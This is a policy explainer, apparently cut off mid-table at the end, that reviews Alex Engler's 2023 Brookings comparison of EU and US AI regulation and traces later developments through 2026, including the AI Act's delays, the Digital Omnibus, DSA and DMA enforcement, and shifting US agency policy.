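# Alex Engler's 2023 Brookings comparison of EU and US AI regulation

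## What the paper compared and what it concluded

*The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation* is a policy paper by Alex Engler that the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, published in April 2023. Engler compared how the European Union and the US federal government were setting out to control the risks of AI in uses from hiring software to facial recognition. He found that the two governments agreed almost completely on what trustworthy AI should be like, but he saw "far more areas of divergence than convergence" in their actual rules. He expected the gap to cause the most trouble in AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a school place, and in the algorithms that run online platforms.

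Engler came to the subject as a data scientist. According to *Alex Engler*, a profile by the Washington think tank ITIF, he took leave from his Brookings fellowship between October 2021 and March 2022, first to work at a graduate school in Berlin and then to study the EU's AI legislation at a research center in Brussels. He later advised on AI policy at the White House and now directs a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, according to the university's *Welcoming Our New Staff*.

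In February 2022, during that leave, he had published a more hopeful article, *The EU and U.S. are starting to align on AI regulation*. He cited several actions by the Biden administration. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, had started work on rules that could cover discrimination and fraud by AI. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against job discrimination, had announced an initiative on AI in hiring, and five financial regulators had opened an inquiry into AI at financial institutions. Engler thought the areas covered were beginning to resemble the EU's list of high-risk uses. He thought the US might even end up ahead in practice, since the EU's law would need years to take effect.

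By 2023 Engler had changed his estimate of how far such moves could go. He still thought some US agencies were ahead of their European counterparts, but he now doubted they had the legal power to finish the work. Meanwhile the EU had passed two large laws on online platforms, and Congress had passed nothing comparable. His view changed less than the two titles suggest, because in the 2022 Brookings article he had already cautioned that a shared ambition does not make consistent rules likely. That article also pointed to a 2009 analysis that documented thousands of regulatory differences and trade barriers between the EU and the US.

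### The US approach in April 2023

The US had no general law on AI. Its approach was sectoral, with each agency applying the laws it already enforced to AI in its field. The White House had tried to steer the agencies, beginning with Executive Order 13859 of February 2019, in which President Trump told the Office of Management and Budget to issue guidance on regulating AI.

The guidance, M-21-06, came out in November 2020, 15 months late. In *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, the office's director, Russell Vought (2020), gave agencies ten principles to consider, including public trust, fairness, disclosure and safety. He told them to consider new rules only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary, and to compare an AI system's risks with those of whatever it would replace. He also warned against a precautionary approach that held AI to "an impossibly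 high standard".

The order and the guidance required agencies to write plans for regulating AI, but few complied. Researchers at Stanford reported in December 2022 that only five of 41 major agencies had produced a plan, and Engler called even that count generous, because only the Department of Health and Human Services had been thorough. That department listed 12 statutes that gave it authority over AI, the information it was already collecting, and the uses it expected to see, mostly in detecting illness. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, the conference version of the Stanford work, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) put the failure rate at about 88%. They searched only public documents, so an unpublished plan would count as missing, but the plans were partly meant to inform the public.

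Lawrence and colleagues give a slightly different explanation from Engler's. He put most weight on missing legal powers, while they blamed vague mandates and a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leaders. They could verify that fewer than 40% of 45 requirements across three federal AI measures had been implemented. If they are right, new statutes alone would not have closed the gap with the EU.

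The Biden administration did not press for the missing plans. In October 2022 it published the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which set out five principles. Automated systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate and should respect data privacy. People should also get notice and an explanation when such a system affects them, and should be able to turn to a human instead. In a disclaimer, *About this document*, the office stated that the Blueprint is non-binding and is not US government policy.

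Engler described the agencies' response as uneven, with some making serious efforts and others saying nothing. Later evidence mostly supports this. Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024), in *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, reviewed the public records of 15 federal departments and found that five had mentioned the Blueprint by name. Twelve had done work that fitted at least one of its principles, but much of that work grew out of earlier efforts or responded to executive orders, which departments must obey. A department's failure to mention the Blueprint is weak evidence that it ignored the advice, since a department that followed it had no particular reason to cite it.

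So the agencies fell back on older powers, and the Brookings paper shows how unevenly those powers covered the ground:

- The FTC could use its authority over "unfair and deceptive" practices against false advertising and some misuse of data.
- The EEOC could enforce non-discrimination in AI hiring and require a non-AI alternative for people with disabilities, but could impose only some transparency.
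- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) required lenders to explain an AI system's refusal of credit, and could perhaps enforce non-discrimination as well.
- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published good practices for AI in medical devices and a list of such devices on the market.

No agency in any sector, Engler concluded, had the authority to enforce all of the principles in the Blueprint or in the 2019 order.

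The US had also invested in voluntary tools. The main one was the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal body that develops standards and tests. The framework works for any sector and divides AI risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers the policies and responsibilities that apply across the other three. "Map" means working out the setting in which a system will operate and what could go wrong there, "measure" means assessing and tracking those risks, and "manage" means deciding which to act on and acting on them. NIST left the decision about how much risk is acceptable to each organization and the laws that already bind it.

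### The EU approach in April 2023

The EU was regulating AI through binding laws, each for a different digital setting. Its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applied to AI in two ways. It bars algorithms from making decisions that significantly affect people's legal rights without any human supervision. Under this rule, Uber had to reinstate six drivers in 2021 after a default ruling that its system alone had fired them. The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of such systems, although companies such as home insurers had given only limited answers when customers asked.

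The EU AI Act was still a draft when Engler wrote. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed it in April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had settled its own version in December 2022, and the European Parliament was still debating. Engler drew on all three, and the outline was clear enough. The draft sorted uses of AI by risk. It would ban a few practices, including social scoring (rating people on their behavior or character) and, with important exceptions, biometric identification by police in public spaces. For chatbots and deepfakes, it would only require disclosure that they were AI.

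The draft dealt mainly with high-risk AI systems. One group was AI inside products that the EU already regulated for safety, such as medical devices, vehicles, toys and elevators. The other was a list of sensitive uses: hiring and managing workers, access to education and financial services, public benefits, policing, border control and the courts. A company that supplied a high-risk system would have to meet standards of data quality, accuracy, robustness and non-discrimination. It would also have to keep records, run a risk management system, provide for human oversight and submit a conformity assessment, a documented declaration that the system met the rules. Systems on the list of sensitive uses would go into a public EU database. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Harmonised standards were to supply the technical detail. Those who follow these European technical standards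 are legally presumed to comply with the law, and Engler expected writing them to be a very significant challenge.

The final law kept that structure. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk, the lowest being minimal or no risk, and nine banned practices. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on December 2, 2026. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 7% of turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties in 2026, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, puts the Act's full effect in 2028.

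Two further laws had already passed when Engler wrote. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large online platforms to explain their recommendation algorithms, undergo independent audits and share data with researchers. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) bars the biggest technology companies, known as gatekeepers under the law, from favoring their own products over rivals', for example in search rankings.

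### Shared principles, separate rules

Engler compared the principles in the draft AI Act with those in the NIST framework and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and found "near perfect overlap". He cited NIST's *Crosswalk*, a two-page table that lines up the wording of these documents. For example, it matches "fair – with harmful bias managed" in the NIST framework with "non-discrimination" in the EU draft and "algorithmic discrimination protections" in the Blueprint.

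This kind of match is real but limited, because officials who choose the same words may still reach different verdicts on the same hiring tool. The label "risk-based" also fits both governments' approaches, but it meant different things in each. For Vought, it meant weighing costs against benefits and accepting an AI system that made things safer than they would be without it. In the draft AI Act, it broadly meant that duties applied to any use on a list. Some of the divergence was therefore already present in how the two governments used the same terms.

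Engler went beyond general principles by listing what each government had done or was planning for eight kinds of AI application. Four of the US entries in his table are "NA".

| Use of AI | EU, April 2023 | US, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions about people (hiring, education, finance) | GDPR: a human in significant decisions. Draft AI Act: quality standards, risk management, conformity assessment | Patchwork oversight by agencies, linked to the AI Bill of Rights |
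| Consumer products (medical devices, cars, planes) | Draft AI Act: new AI standards inside existing product regulation | Separate adjustments by individual agencies |
| Chatbots | Draft AI Act: duty to disclose that the chatbot is AI | NA |
| Social media recommendation and moderation | DSA: transparency and independent research | NA |
| E-commerce algorithms | DMA: limits on self-preferencing. Also single antitrust cases | NA |
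| Foundation models and generative AI | Drafts of the AI Act: possible quality and risk management duties | NA |
| Facial recognition | Draft AI Act: restrictions on remote identification. Also fines under GDPR | NIST tests of accuracy and fairness |
| Targeted advertising | GDPR: fines on Meta. DSA: no targeting of children, limits on profiling, explanations and user control | Single cases against Meta and Twitter |

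The filled cells list agency adjustments, laboratory tests and lawsuits rather than new acts of Congress. These measures can all matter, but none gives a company a general rule to follow.

Engler did not think every difference would lead to conflict. He had little concern about physical products, because many American manufacturers already met stricter European safety rules, and he predicted a "Brussels Effect", in which trading partners adopt EU standards. He saw significant misalignment already under way on AI models used to make decisions about people, but he noted that companies often tailor these models to one country and language anyway, so conflicting rules would do less immediate harm. He worried more about platforms, because they connect users across borders and are harder to run under several sets of rules. He thought the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a negotiating forum set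 up in 2021, had made a good start on AI, and he closed with four recommendations for bringing the two sides closer.

The EU has since turned the draft's restrictions on facial recognition into law. The AI Act bans untargeted scraping of images to build face databases, as well as real-time biometric identification by law enforcement in public places. The ban has exceptions, and Italy had begun using real-time facial recognition by October 2026, according to McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (2026). The US has not settled whether federal agencies may use the technology. A bill that five Democratic lawmakers reintroduced in September 2026 would stop them from using it unless Congress explicitly authorized it, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026) and Kimery's *US lawmakers revive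 broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (2026). In practice, however, use is expanding. Cox's *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (2026) reported that the immigration enforcement agency planned to offer potentially more than a thousand other agencies an app that checks immigration status from a face. The DSA's limits on targeted advertising have applied to online platforms across the EU, except the smallest firms, since February 2024.

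### Method and limits

Engler read statutes, drafts, executive orders, agency guidance and the research on them, so the table records what governments had written down or announced. It does not show which rules regulators enforce and which they neglect, and the difference can be large. Engler had observed in the 2022 Brookings article that most of the significant GDPR penalties came four years after the law's passage. The comparison also sets finished laws beside unfinished ones, since five of the eight EU entries depend wholly or partly on the AI Act, which had not yet passed.

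Engler focused on the topics with the most effect across borders and listed what he left out in an appendix to the paper. The largest omission was government use of AI, including policing and public benefits, which he considered mainly a domestic matter. He also left out military AI, which in Europe is the responsibility of the member states, and effects on labor markets, which governments do not mainly treat as a question of regulation. He excluded data privacy because others had covered it at length, along with the policies of individual EU member states and US states.

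Some of these boundaries are hard to maintain. The GDPR is a privacy law, yet it supplies part of the EU entry in three of the eight rows. The dispute over facial recognition is now largely about police and immigration officers, and Engler excluded their use of AI. He mentioned state bills in California, Connecticut and Vermont and expected trouble over preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, but he left the bills out of the comparison. An "NA" in the US column therefore means that he found nothing to report at the federal level, and a company in California might still have had a state bill to consider.

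Brookings disclosed that it receives general, unrestricted donations from Google, Amazon and Meta, and said that no donation had influenced the findings. The table lists all three companies as targets of European or American enforcement, and the US platform law Engler called for would have placed new duties on them.

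## AI in hiring, credit and regulated products

Engler expected much trouble between the EU and the US over only one of the draft AI Act's two groups of high-risk systems, AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. The 2023 Brookings paper predicted "significant misalignment" there because American agencies lacked the powers the Act would create. Even a useful American rule might not closely match the Act's requirements. Engler's example was a rule the Securities and Exchange Commission might be able to impose, requiring software that recommends investments to serve the investor's best interests.

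Engler was much less worried about AI inside physical products such as medical devices, where he thought a Brussels Effect was "very likely". The AI Act would only add to a safety assessment American manufacturers already went through to sell in Europe.

### When a company follows EU rules everywhere

In the de facto Brussels Effect, companies apply EU rules outside the EU because a single way of working is simpler. In the de jure Brussels Effect, other governments pass similar laws, partly because those companies then oppose any rule that conflicts with what they have already built. Engler's test concerns the de facto form. An American company that sells in Europe has to follow EU rules there, and it will also follow them elsewhere if that costs less than "differentiation", meaning separate development processes for separate markets.

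Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) break down these costs in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. A company that stays in the European market pays the fixed cost of complying there whether it offers one version everywhere or two. The comparison is therefore between the cost of extending compliance to everyone else, such as hiring more people to oversee the system, and the cost of maintaining a second version, working out which customers should get it and documenting both. The cost of a second version depends heavily on how early in development the two have to split. A rule about training data may force a company to train two models, which Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking", while a rule about a label on the screen needs only a small change at the end.

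To illustrate the test with invented figures, suppose one company sells a CV-screening tool and has trained ten separate models for employers outside the EU because jobs and languages differ. Another company sells 4,000 medical scanners with built-in AI outside the EU each year.

| Invented example | Yearly cost of applying EU rules outside the EU | Yearly cost of a separate non-EU version | Cheaper choice |
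|---|---|---|---|
| CV-screening tool, all EU duties | 10 models × €100,000 = €1,000,000 | €150,000 | EU rules in the EU only |
| CV-screening tool, record-keeping alone | 10 models × €2,000 = €20,000 | €50,000 | EU rule everywhere |
| Medical scanner, all EU duties | 4,000 scanners × €50 = €200,000 | €3,000,000 | EU rules everywhere |

The CV-screening company already has separate models, and each would need its own data checks, tests and human oversight, but the company could easily copy a logging function for record-keeping from one model to another. A second version of the scanner could require a second production process and new clinical studies.

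These sums leave out the effect on sales. Siegmann and Anderljung add that customers outside the EU may pay more for a product that meets EU rules because they trust it, or may avoid it if the rules have made it worse. In the example, the CV-screening company saves €850,000 a year by limiting the full set of duties to the EU, so it would need at least that much extra annual profit from customers elsewhere to justify applying them everywhere.

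Engler had made the case in more detail in *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, an article Brookings published in June 2022. He argued that manufacturers prefer one set of rules because any variation in a product needs another conveyor belt and more testing, while code is easier to vary. He expected the developer of a CV-screening tool to pick the EU requirements that were easy to apply everywhere and drop the expensive ones outside Europe. He made an exception for hiring software on international platforms such as LinkedIn. Its algorithms learn from one worldwide network of users, so the company would find it hard to separate a European version from the rest.

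The conveyor belt example is a weaker argument for products whose important features are in software. Siegmann and Anderljung describe how Tesla responded to revised European rules on driver assistance by cutting back its Autopilot functions in Europe with a software update and leaving its cars elsewhere unchanged. Although cars are physical products, Tesla could still differentiate them by region cheaply.

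Engler concluded that the Brussels Effect would be limited. He thought that even for products, foreign companies, governments and international standards bodies would help shape the rules. Siegmann and Anderljung argued for a stronger effect, and thought both forms likely for parts of the Act. But they and Engler mostly agreed on the uses discussed here. They considered a de facto effect likely for medical devices and unlikely for credit scoring, which national or regional companies mostly carry out under local rules. Their summary lists some worker management systems among the most likely cases, but they are unsure in their detailed analysis, partly because the signs of a good employee may differ between regions.

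Siegmann and Anderljung's larger difference with Engler was over reputation. They suggested that if the AI Act became the accepted standard for responsible AI, companies might follow it even for uses the law did not class as high-risk. They also noted that one requirement could weaken the Act's influence. The draft required training data to take account of where a system would be used. If regulators read this strictly, companies would have to train separate models for Europe, and once they had paid to do so, they would have less reason to apply EU rules elsewhere.

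Nobody can yet observe the de facto effect of the high-risk rules, because they do not apply until December 2027. Later writers have leaned towards Engler's view. *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, said it was too soon to judge the theory empirically, but argued from the nature of the AI market and the design of the Act that it may overestimate the law's global impact. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, reported that the Act had inspired few copies abroad. It added that a few technology giants might still find it cheaper to build a single version to EU specifications, in which case their suppliers would have to follow the rules too.

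### The final high-risk rules and their delay

The final AI Act kept most of the draft's duties for providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, including a duty to monitor a system after sale. It also places duties on the organizations that use these systems. An employer must tell applicants when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and a bank must assess the effect on fundamental rights before it uses AI to judge a person's creditworthiness.

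A system on the list of sensitive uses can be exempt from these duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so software that ranks applicants by their likely performance would remain high-risk.

Engler reported that the draft set a maximum fine of 6% of worldwide turnover. The final law sets a higher maximum for banned practices but a lower one for high-risk systems, where a breach can cost up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures.

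The duties are broad, and companies were waiting for harmonised standards that would define, for example, what adequate accuracy means in practice. Engler warned in 2023 that the EU needed many such standards in a short time and had little earlier work to build on. He was right about the difficulty. CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies responsible for writing the standards, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They were still working on them at the start of September 2026, a month after the rules on listed uses had originally been due to apply.

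Standards were only part of the reason for the delay. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, pointed out that they are voluntary, since a company can show compliance in other ways. She thought the more substantial cause was that many member states had been slow to set up the national authorities needed to enforce the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives both reasons for postponing the rules.

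According to the Official Journal, the Council adopted the Omnibus on June 29, 2026, and the law took effect on July 27, six days before the rules for hiring and credit were due to apply. Those rules now start on December 2, 2027, a delay of 16 months. The rules for AI in products start on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation, reminded its members in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) that the December 2027 date covers AI that assesses people's creditworthiness.

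Many systems will not have to comply even then. If a company puts a hiring tool on the EU market before December 2, 2027, it can keep selling the tool without complying until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption may not last long for software that developers redesign often, but it gives them a reason to release a product before the deadline and then avoid significant design changes.

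### Sectoral flexibility and the Digital Omnibus

Engler recommended that the EU allow "more flexibility in the sectoral implementation" of the Act. He thought a single set of requirements would suit some uses badly, and that adjusting the rules for each field would make it easier for European regulators to cooperate with American agencies. He suggested that national regulators and the European Commission jointly decide which applications to cover and how to adapt the details, so that the rules would not differ across the 27 member countries.

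The Omnibus provides some of this flexibility for products. The Commission can limit duties in the AI Act where a product safety law already gives equal or better corresponding protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. It must specify which systems and duties are affected by August 2, 2027, and the European Parliament or the Council can block its decision. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) named medical devices, toys, lifts and watercraft among the sectors that could benefit.

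Under the Omnibus, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The Omnibus instead requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028. This is close to the American sectoral approach in form, since the machinery law becomes the main source of the rules, but their content still has to reflect the AI Act.

The Omnibus also narrows which AI in products counts as high-risk. A component has a "safety function" only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A feature meant solely for convenience or better performance does not qualify, but a component still counts if its failure would endanger someone.

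The power to limit duties applies only to AI in regulated products, so a CV-screening tool and a credit-scoring model remain under the same general requirements despite having little in common. The Commission can add uses to the list or remove them, but it could already do so before the Omnibus. The EU therefore introduced flexibility for regulated products, where Engler expected the least conflict with the US, but not for hiring and credit, where he expected the most. The EU justified the change as a way to avoid duplication and reduce paperwork for companies, whereas Engler wanted easier cooperation with American regulators as well as better rules.

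A company usually needs to know people's ethnicity to find out whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, but EU privacy law makes this data difficult to use. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process it to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. In a smaller change that could matter a great deal for hiring and lending, the Omnibus extends this permission to the organizations that use the systems. An employer or a bank can then run the check itself, but is not required to.

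In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo called the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the Act's problems lie in its design. Its standards have to work across fields as different as health care and policing, so a standard that suits one may be nearly useless in another. The Omnibus lets a single inspection body check a product under both the AI Act and the product's own safety law, but few bodies are qualified to do so. A company that could not comply because a standard was missing may still not have that standard by the new deadline.

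Raposo's criticism fits hiring and credit well, since the main change there was the date. It is less fair to the changes for products, where the Commission can now remove duties, and most of the Act no longer applies to machinery. How much that matters depends on decisions the Commission has until 2027 and 2028 to make. *The AI Omnibus*, by AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, instead attacked the law as deregulation that weakened safeguards before they applied. AlgorithmWatch and Raposo want different things from the AI Act, but both thought the EU should have put more work into finishing the standards.

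### New powers for American agencies

Engler's main advice to the US was to find out what its agencies could already do about AI and then give them the powers they lacked. In August 2023, Brookings also published his detailed plan for this, the Critical Algorithmic Systems Classification (CASC). It would have given agencies new powers to demand evidence about algorithms and write binding rules for the most important ones.

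In an interview for FedScoop's *A new idea for AI regulation*, Engler used hiring as his example. If the EEOC suspected that hiring software was discriminating, it could issue subpoenas for data, code and models and interview the companies involved. It would then have to show that this type of software met three criteria:

- It could harm people's access to health care, economic opportunity or essential services.
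- It affected a large number of people, or more than a quarter of a particular group, such as an occupation.
- It influenced a process that the EEOC already had legal authority to regulate.

If so, the agency could set requirements for accuracy, non-discrimination, disclosure and the correction of wrong data, and use further subpoenas to check compliance.

The plan would have closed a gap in the regulation of software vendors. Employers increasingly buy hiring software from outside vendors, but the EEOC could not directly enforce anti-discrimination law against a vendor for developing and selling a discriminatory system. Vendors of algorithmic credit scores likewise fell outside the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main law against discrimination in lending. Engler also argued that agencies with flexible powers could more easily align their rules with the EU's. His plan and his advice to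 the EU both aimed to let specialist regulators adjust the rules for each use.

Engler (2023) wrote in *Proposing the CASC* that updating each civil rights and consumer protection law would be better than the CASC, and that most of the experts he consulted agreed. But he considered this politically very difficult, and he told FedScoop that reopening the civil rights laws could weaken them. He expected "some offices" in Congress to consider the CASC seriously. That Congress ended in January 2025 without enacting it.

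President Biden tried to make fuller use of agencies' existing powers through Executive Order 14110, which he signed in October 2023. The order told the Labor Department to advise federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they hire with AI, and encouraged the CFPB to have lenders check their models for bias. An executive order cannot give an agency powers that Congress has not granted, so the gaps Engler had identified remained. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

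The agencies later dropped much of the work that Engler had credited them with. The EEOC took its guidance on AI in hiring off its website in January 2025. In April Trump told agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. Most complaints about biased algorithms are disparate-impact complaints, since few developers intend to discriminate. In May the CFPB withdrew dozens of guidance documents, including one on the algorithmic scores that employers buy about workers. In December the FTC set aside an order it had imposed a year earlier on Rytr, whose AI tool could produce fake customer reviews.

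The underlying laws did not change, so employment discrimination remained illegal and lenders still had to give reasons for refusing credit. But Engler mostly blamed missing legal powers, and his diagnosis is weaker here because these agencies dropped guidance they were already entitled to issue. The CASC would also have depended on the same agencies choosing to act. Engler saw part of this risk, warning that new rules take years to write and that a change of president often interrupts them.

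The closest American counterpart to the EU's rules on hiring and credit was a law Colorado passed in May 2024, covering AI that plays a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and similar matters. It required both developers and users of such systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Users also had to assess a system's impact, tell people about it and give them a way to appeal against a decision. The law was due to start in February 2026, but in August 2025, after failing to agree on amendments, the legislature delayed it to June 30, 2026, which gave it another session to rewrite the law. At the end of 2025, neither Colorado's rules nor the EU's rules on hiring and credit were yet binding on employers or lenders.

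## Online platforms, chatbots and general-purpose models

Engler ranked online platforms as the second major source of conflict between the EU and the US, after AI that helps make decisions about people. The EU already had two laws on platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, while Congress was not moving towards consensus on one.

Engler expected the problem to grow as job sites, online courses and securities exchanges also became platforms. A job-matching site cannot show every vacancy to every visitor, so an algorithm chooses which ones each visitor sees. Under the DSA, all but the smallest sites must explain the main factors behind that choice. A site with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks its algorithm creates and offer a version that does not profile people. The AI Act classes software as high-risk if it targets job advertisements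 or filters applicants, so from December 2027 one ranking algorithm could fall under both laws. In the US, the EEOC could pursue the same site for discrimination, but no federal law specifically regulates its ranking.

Engler wanted the US to write a platform law with the EU's in mind. His 2023 Brookings paper also recommended two smaller steps for the meantime. The EU and the US would add recommendation algorithms to their joint work on measuring trustworthy AI, so that both documented these algorithms in the same way. The EU would also let American researchers join the studies of large platforms that the Digital Services Act (DSA) was about to make possible.

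The second step went further than the first. The Trade and Technology Council published a report in April 2024 on how researchers could get data from platforms. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can demand non-public data from the largest platforms. Americans can apply too, but their research must concern risks in the EU.

### Enforcing the EU's platform laws

The European Commission issued its first DSA fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025. It objected to the blue checkmarks X sold, which could expose users to scams, and found that X had obstructed researchers who wanted public data. The Commission approved X's compliance plan in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026), but X is still fighting the fine in court.

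The next fine was closer to Engler's subject. In May 2026 the Commission fined the Chinese shopping platform Temu €200 million for failing to assess its risks properly. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping and had not properly examined whether its own recommendation algorithms helped spread illegal products.

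Since then the Commission has turned to the design of the feeds themselves. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) reported that the Commission's July findings against the two platforms covered infinite scrolling, autoplay and personalized recommendations. In November the Commission told TikTok to change its "For You" feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, written for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, Sarah K (2026) called this scrutiny of design perhaps the most significant development of the period. That may prove right, but the findings against Meta and TikTok are preliminary, and the companies can still contest them. The fines against X and Temu were not for how their recommendation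 algorithms work.

On December 3, 2026, the Commission secured binding commitments from Meta to make illegal content easier to report and moderation decisions easier to challenge, according to Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026). It also issued a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, including AI-generated ones that impersonate public figures. Meta could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover if the Commission confirms that finding.

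The Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA in July 2026 for favoring its own services in search results and restricting app developers. The search part of the fine was €460 million, which Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, put at 0.13% of the turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The law allows up to 10%. The finding did not cover AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google places above its links, so the Commission has yet to decide how the ban on self-preferencing applies to them.

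### The US response

Two days before the Google fine, US lawmakers urged President Trump to open a trade investigation into both EU laws, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*. The day after the fine, Trump said the US would investigate. He had in mind Section 301, a provision of US trade law that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices, and was considering a tariff, Ingham (2026) reported in *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*.

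In September the Justice Department applied to support X's case at the EU's General Court. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) quoted a senior department official who accused the Commission of "regulatory overreach" against companies outside its jurisdiction. A Commission spokesperson answered that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws protecting its citizens.

Engler correctly expected conflict over platforms, but he expected it to arise because companies faced several sets of rules. Since the US never wrote its own rules, the US and the EU are instead arguing about whether the EU may enforce its laws against American companies. Joint documentation of algorithms would have done little to settle that argument.

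Congress has passed only narrow platform laws since 2023. The Take It Down Act of May 2025, for example, gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, after a victim complains. The nearest American counterparts to the cases against TikTok and Meta are the state laws that New York and California passed in 2024 to restrict addictive feeds for children.

### Chatbots

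The EU kept its plan to make chatbots disclose that they are AI. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies that supply chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is already obvious.

The US still has no equivalent federal law, but several states have their own. Since 2019, California has banned passing off bots as human to sell something or influence a vote. Maine passed a disclosure law for commercial chatbots in 2025. New York and California also regulate "companion" chatbots, which simulate a personal relationship. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours that the companion is not human, and California requires similar reminders for children. Both states also require a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

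The EU rule covers more chatbots than the laws in these two states, which place more requirements on the chatbots they cover. The difference should not cost companies much, since they can easily vary a label or a reminder by market.

Telling users that a chatbot is AI does little to limit what it can do. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X who knew that its chatbot Grok was AI asked it to undress real people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, put the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The Commission is investigating under the DSA, and the AI Act's ban on such tools has since taken effect. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or better enforcement of the DSA, which already required X to assess and reduce such risks. As in Engler's example of job sites, two EU laws now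 apply to one AI system inside a platform.

### General-purpose models

In April 2023 the EU was still debating whether the AI Act should cover general-purpose AI models. Engler saw "no strong evidence" that the US planned anything similar.

Engler warned the EU against setting a general standard of accuracy or robustness for general-purpose models. A regulator can test how accurately a CV-screening tool identifies qualified applicants, but a model that writes code, poems and legal summaries has no single task on which to measure its accuracy. Engler thought such a standard would make little sense and could cause "unnecessary splits" in the market for models and the products built on them.

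The final Act mostly avoids this problem by asking for information instead. Since August 2, 2025, a company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU has had to:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- tell the developers who build on the model what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk if a model's training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

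The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Its safety chapter lists four risks that companies must examine: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testing a model for specific dangers is much more practical than testing its general accuracy. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the voluntary code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance another way.

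The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, test models itself and impose fines up to the same general maximum as for high-risk systems. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Biden's Executive Order 14110 made Engler's remark about the US out of date within six months, but the remark became accurate again when Trump revoked the order. The order had also required companies to report safety test results for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An order Trump signed shortly before June 4, 2026, set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, the most advanced ones.

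### A European tool built on an American model

Engler gave an example of how responsibility might get lost between companies. A European developer fine-tunes (further trains) an American company's language model to assess job applicants' cover letters. It can access the model only through an API, a connection that lets one program use another remotely. The developer has to meet the high-risk rules, but it may struggle to prove that a model it cannot inspect is robust or explainable.

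The final Act divides the duties as follows.

| Company | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
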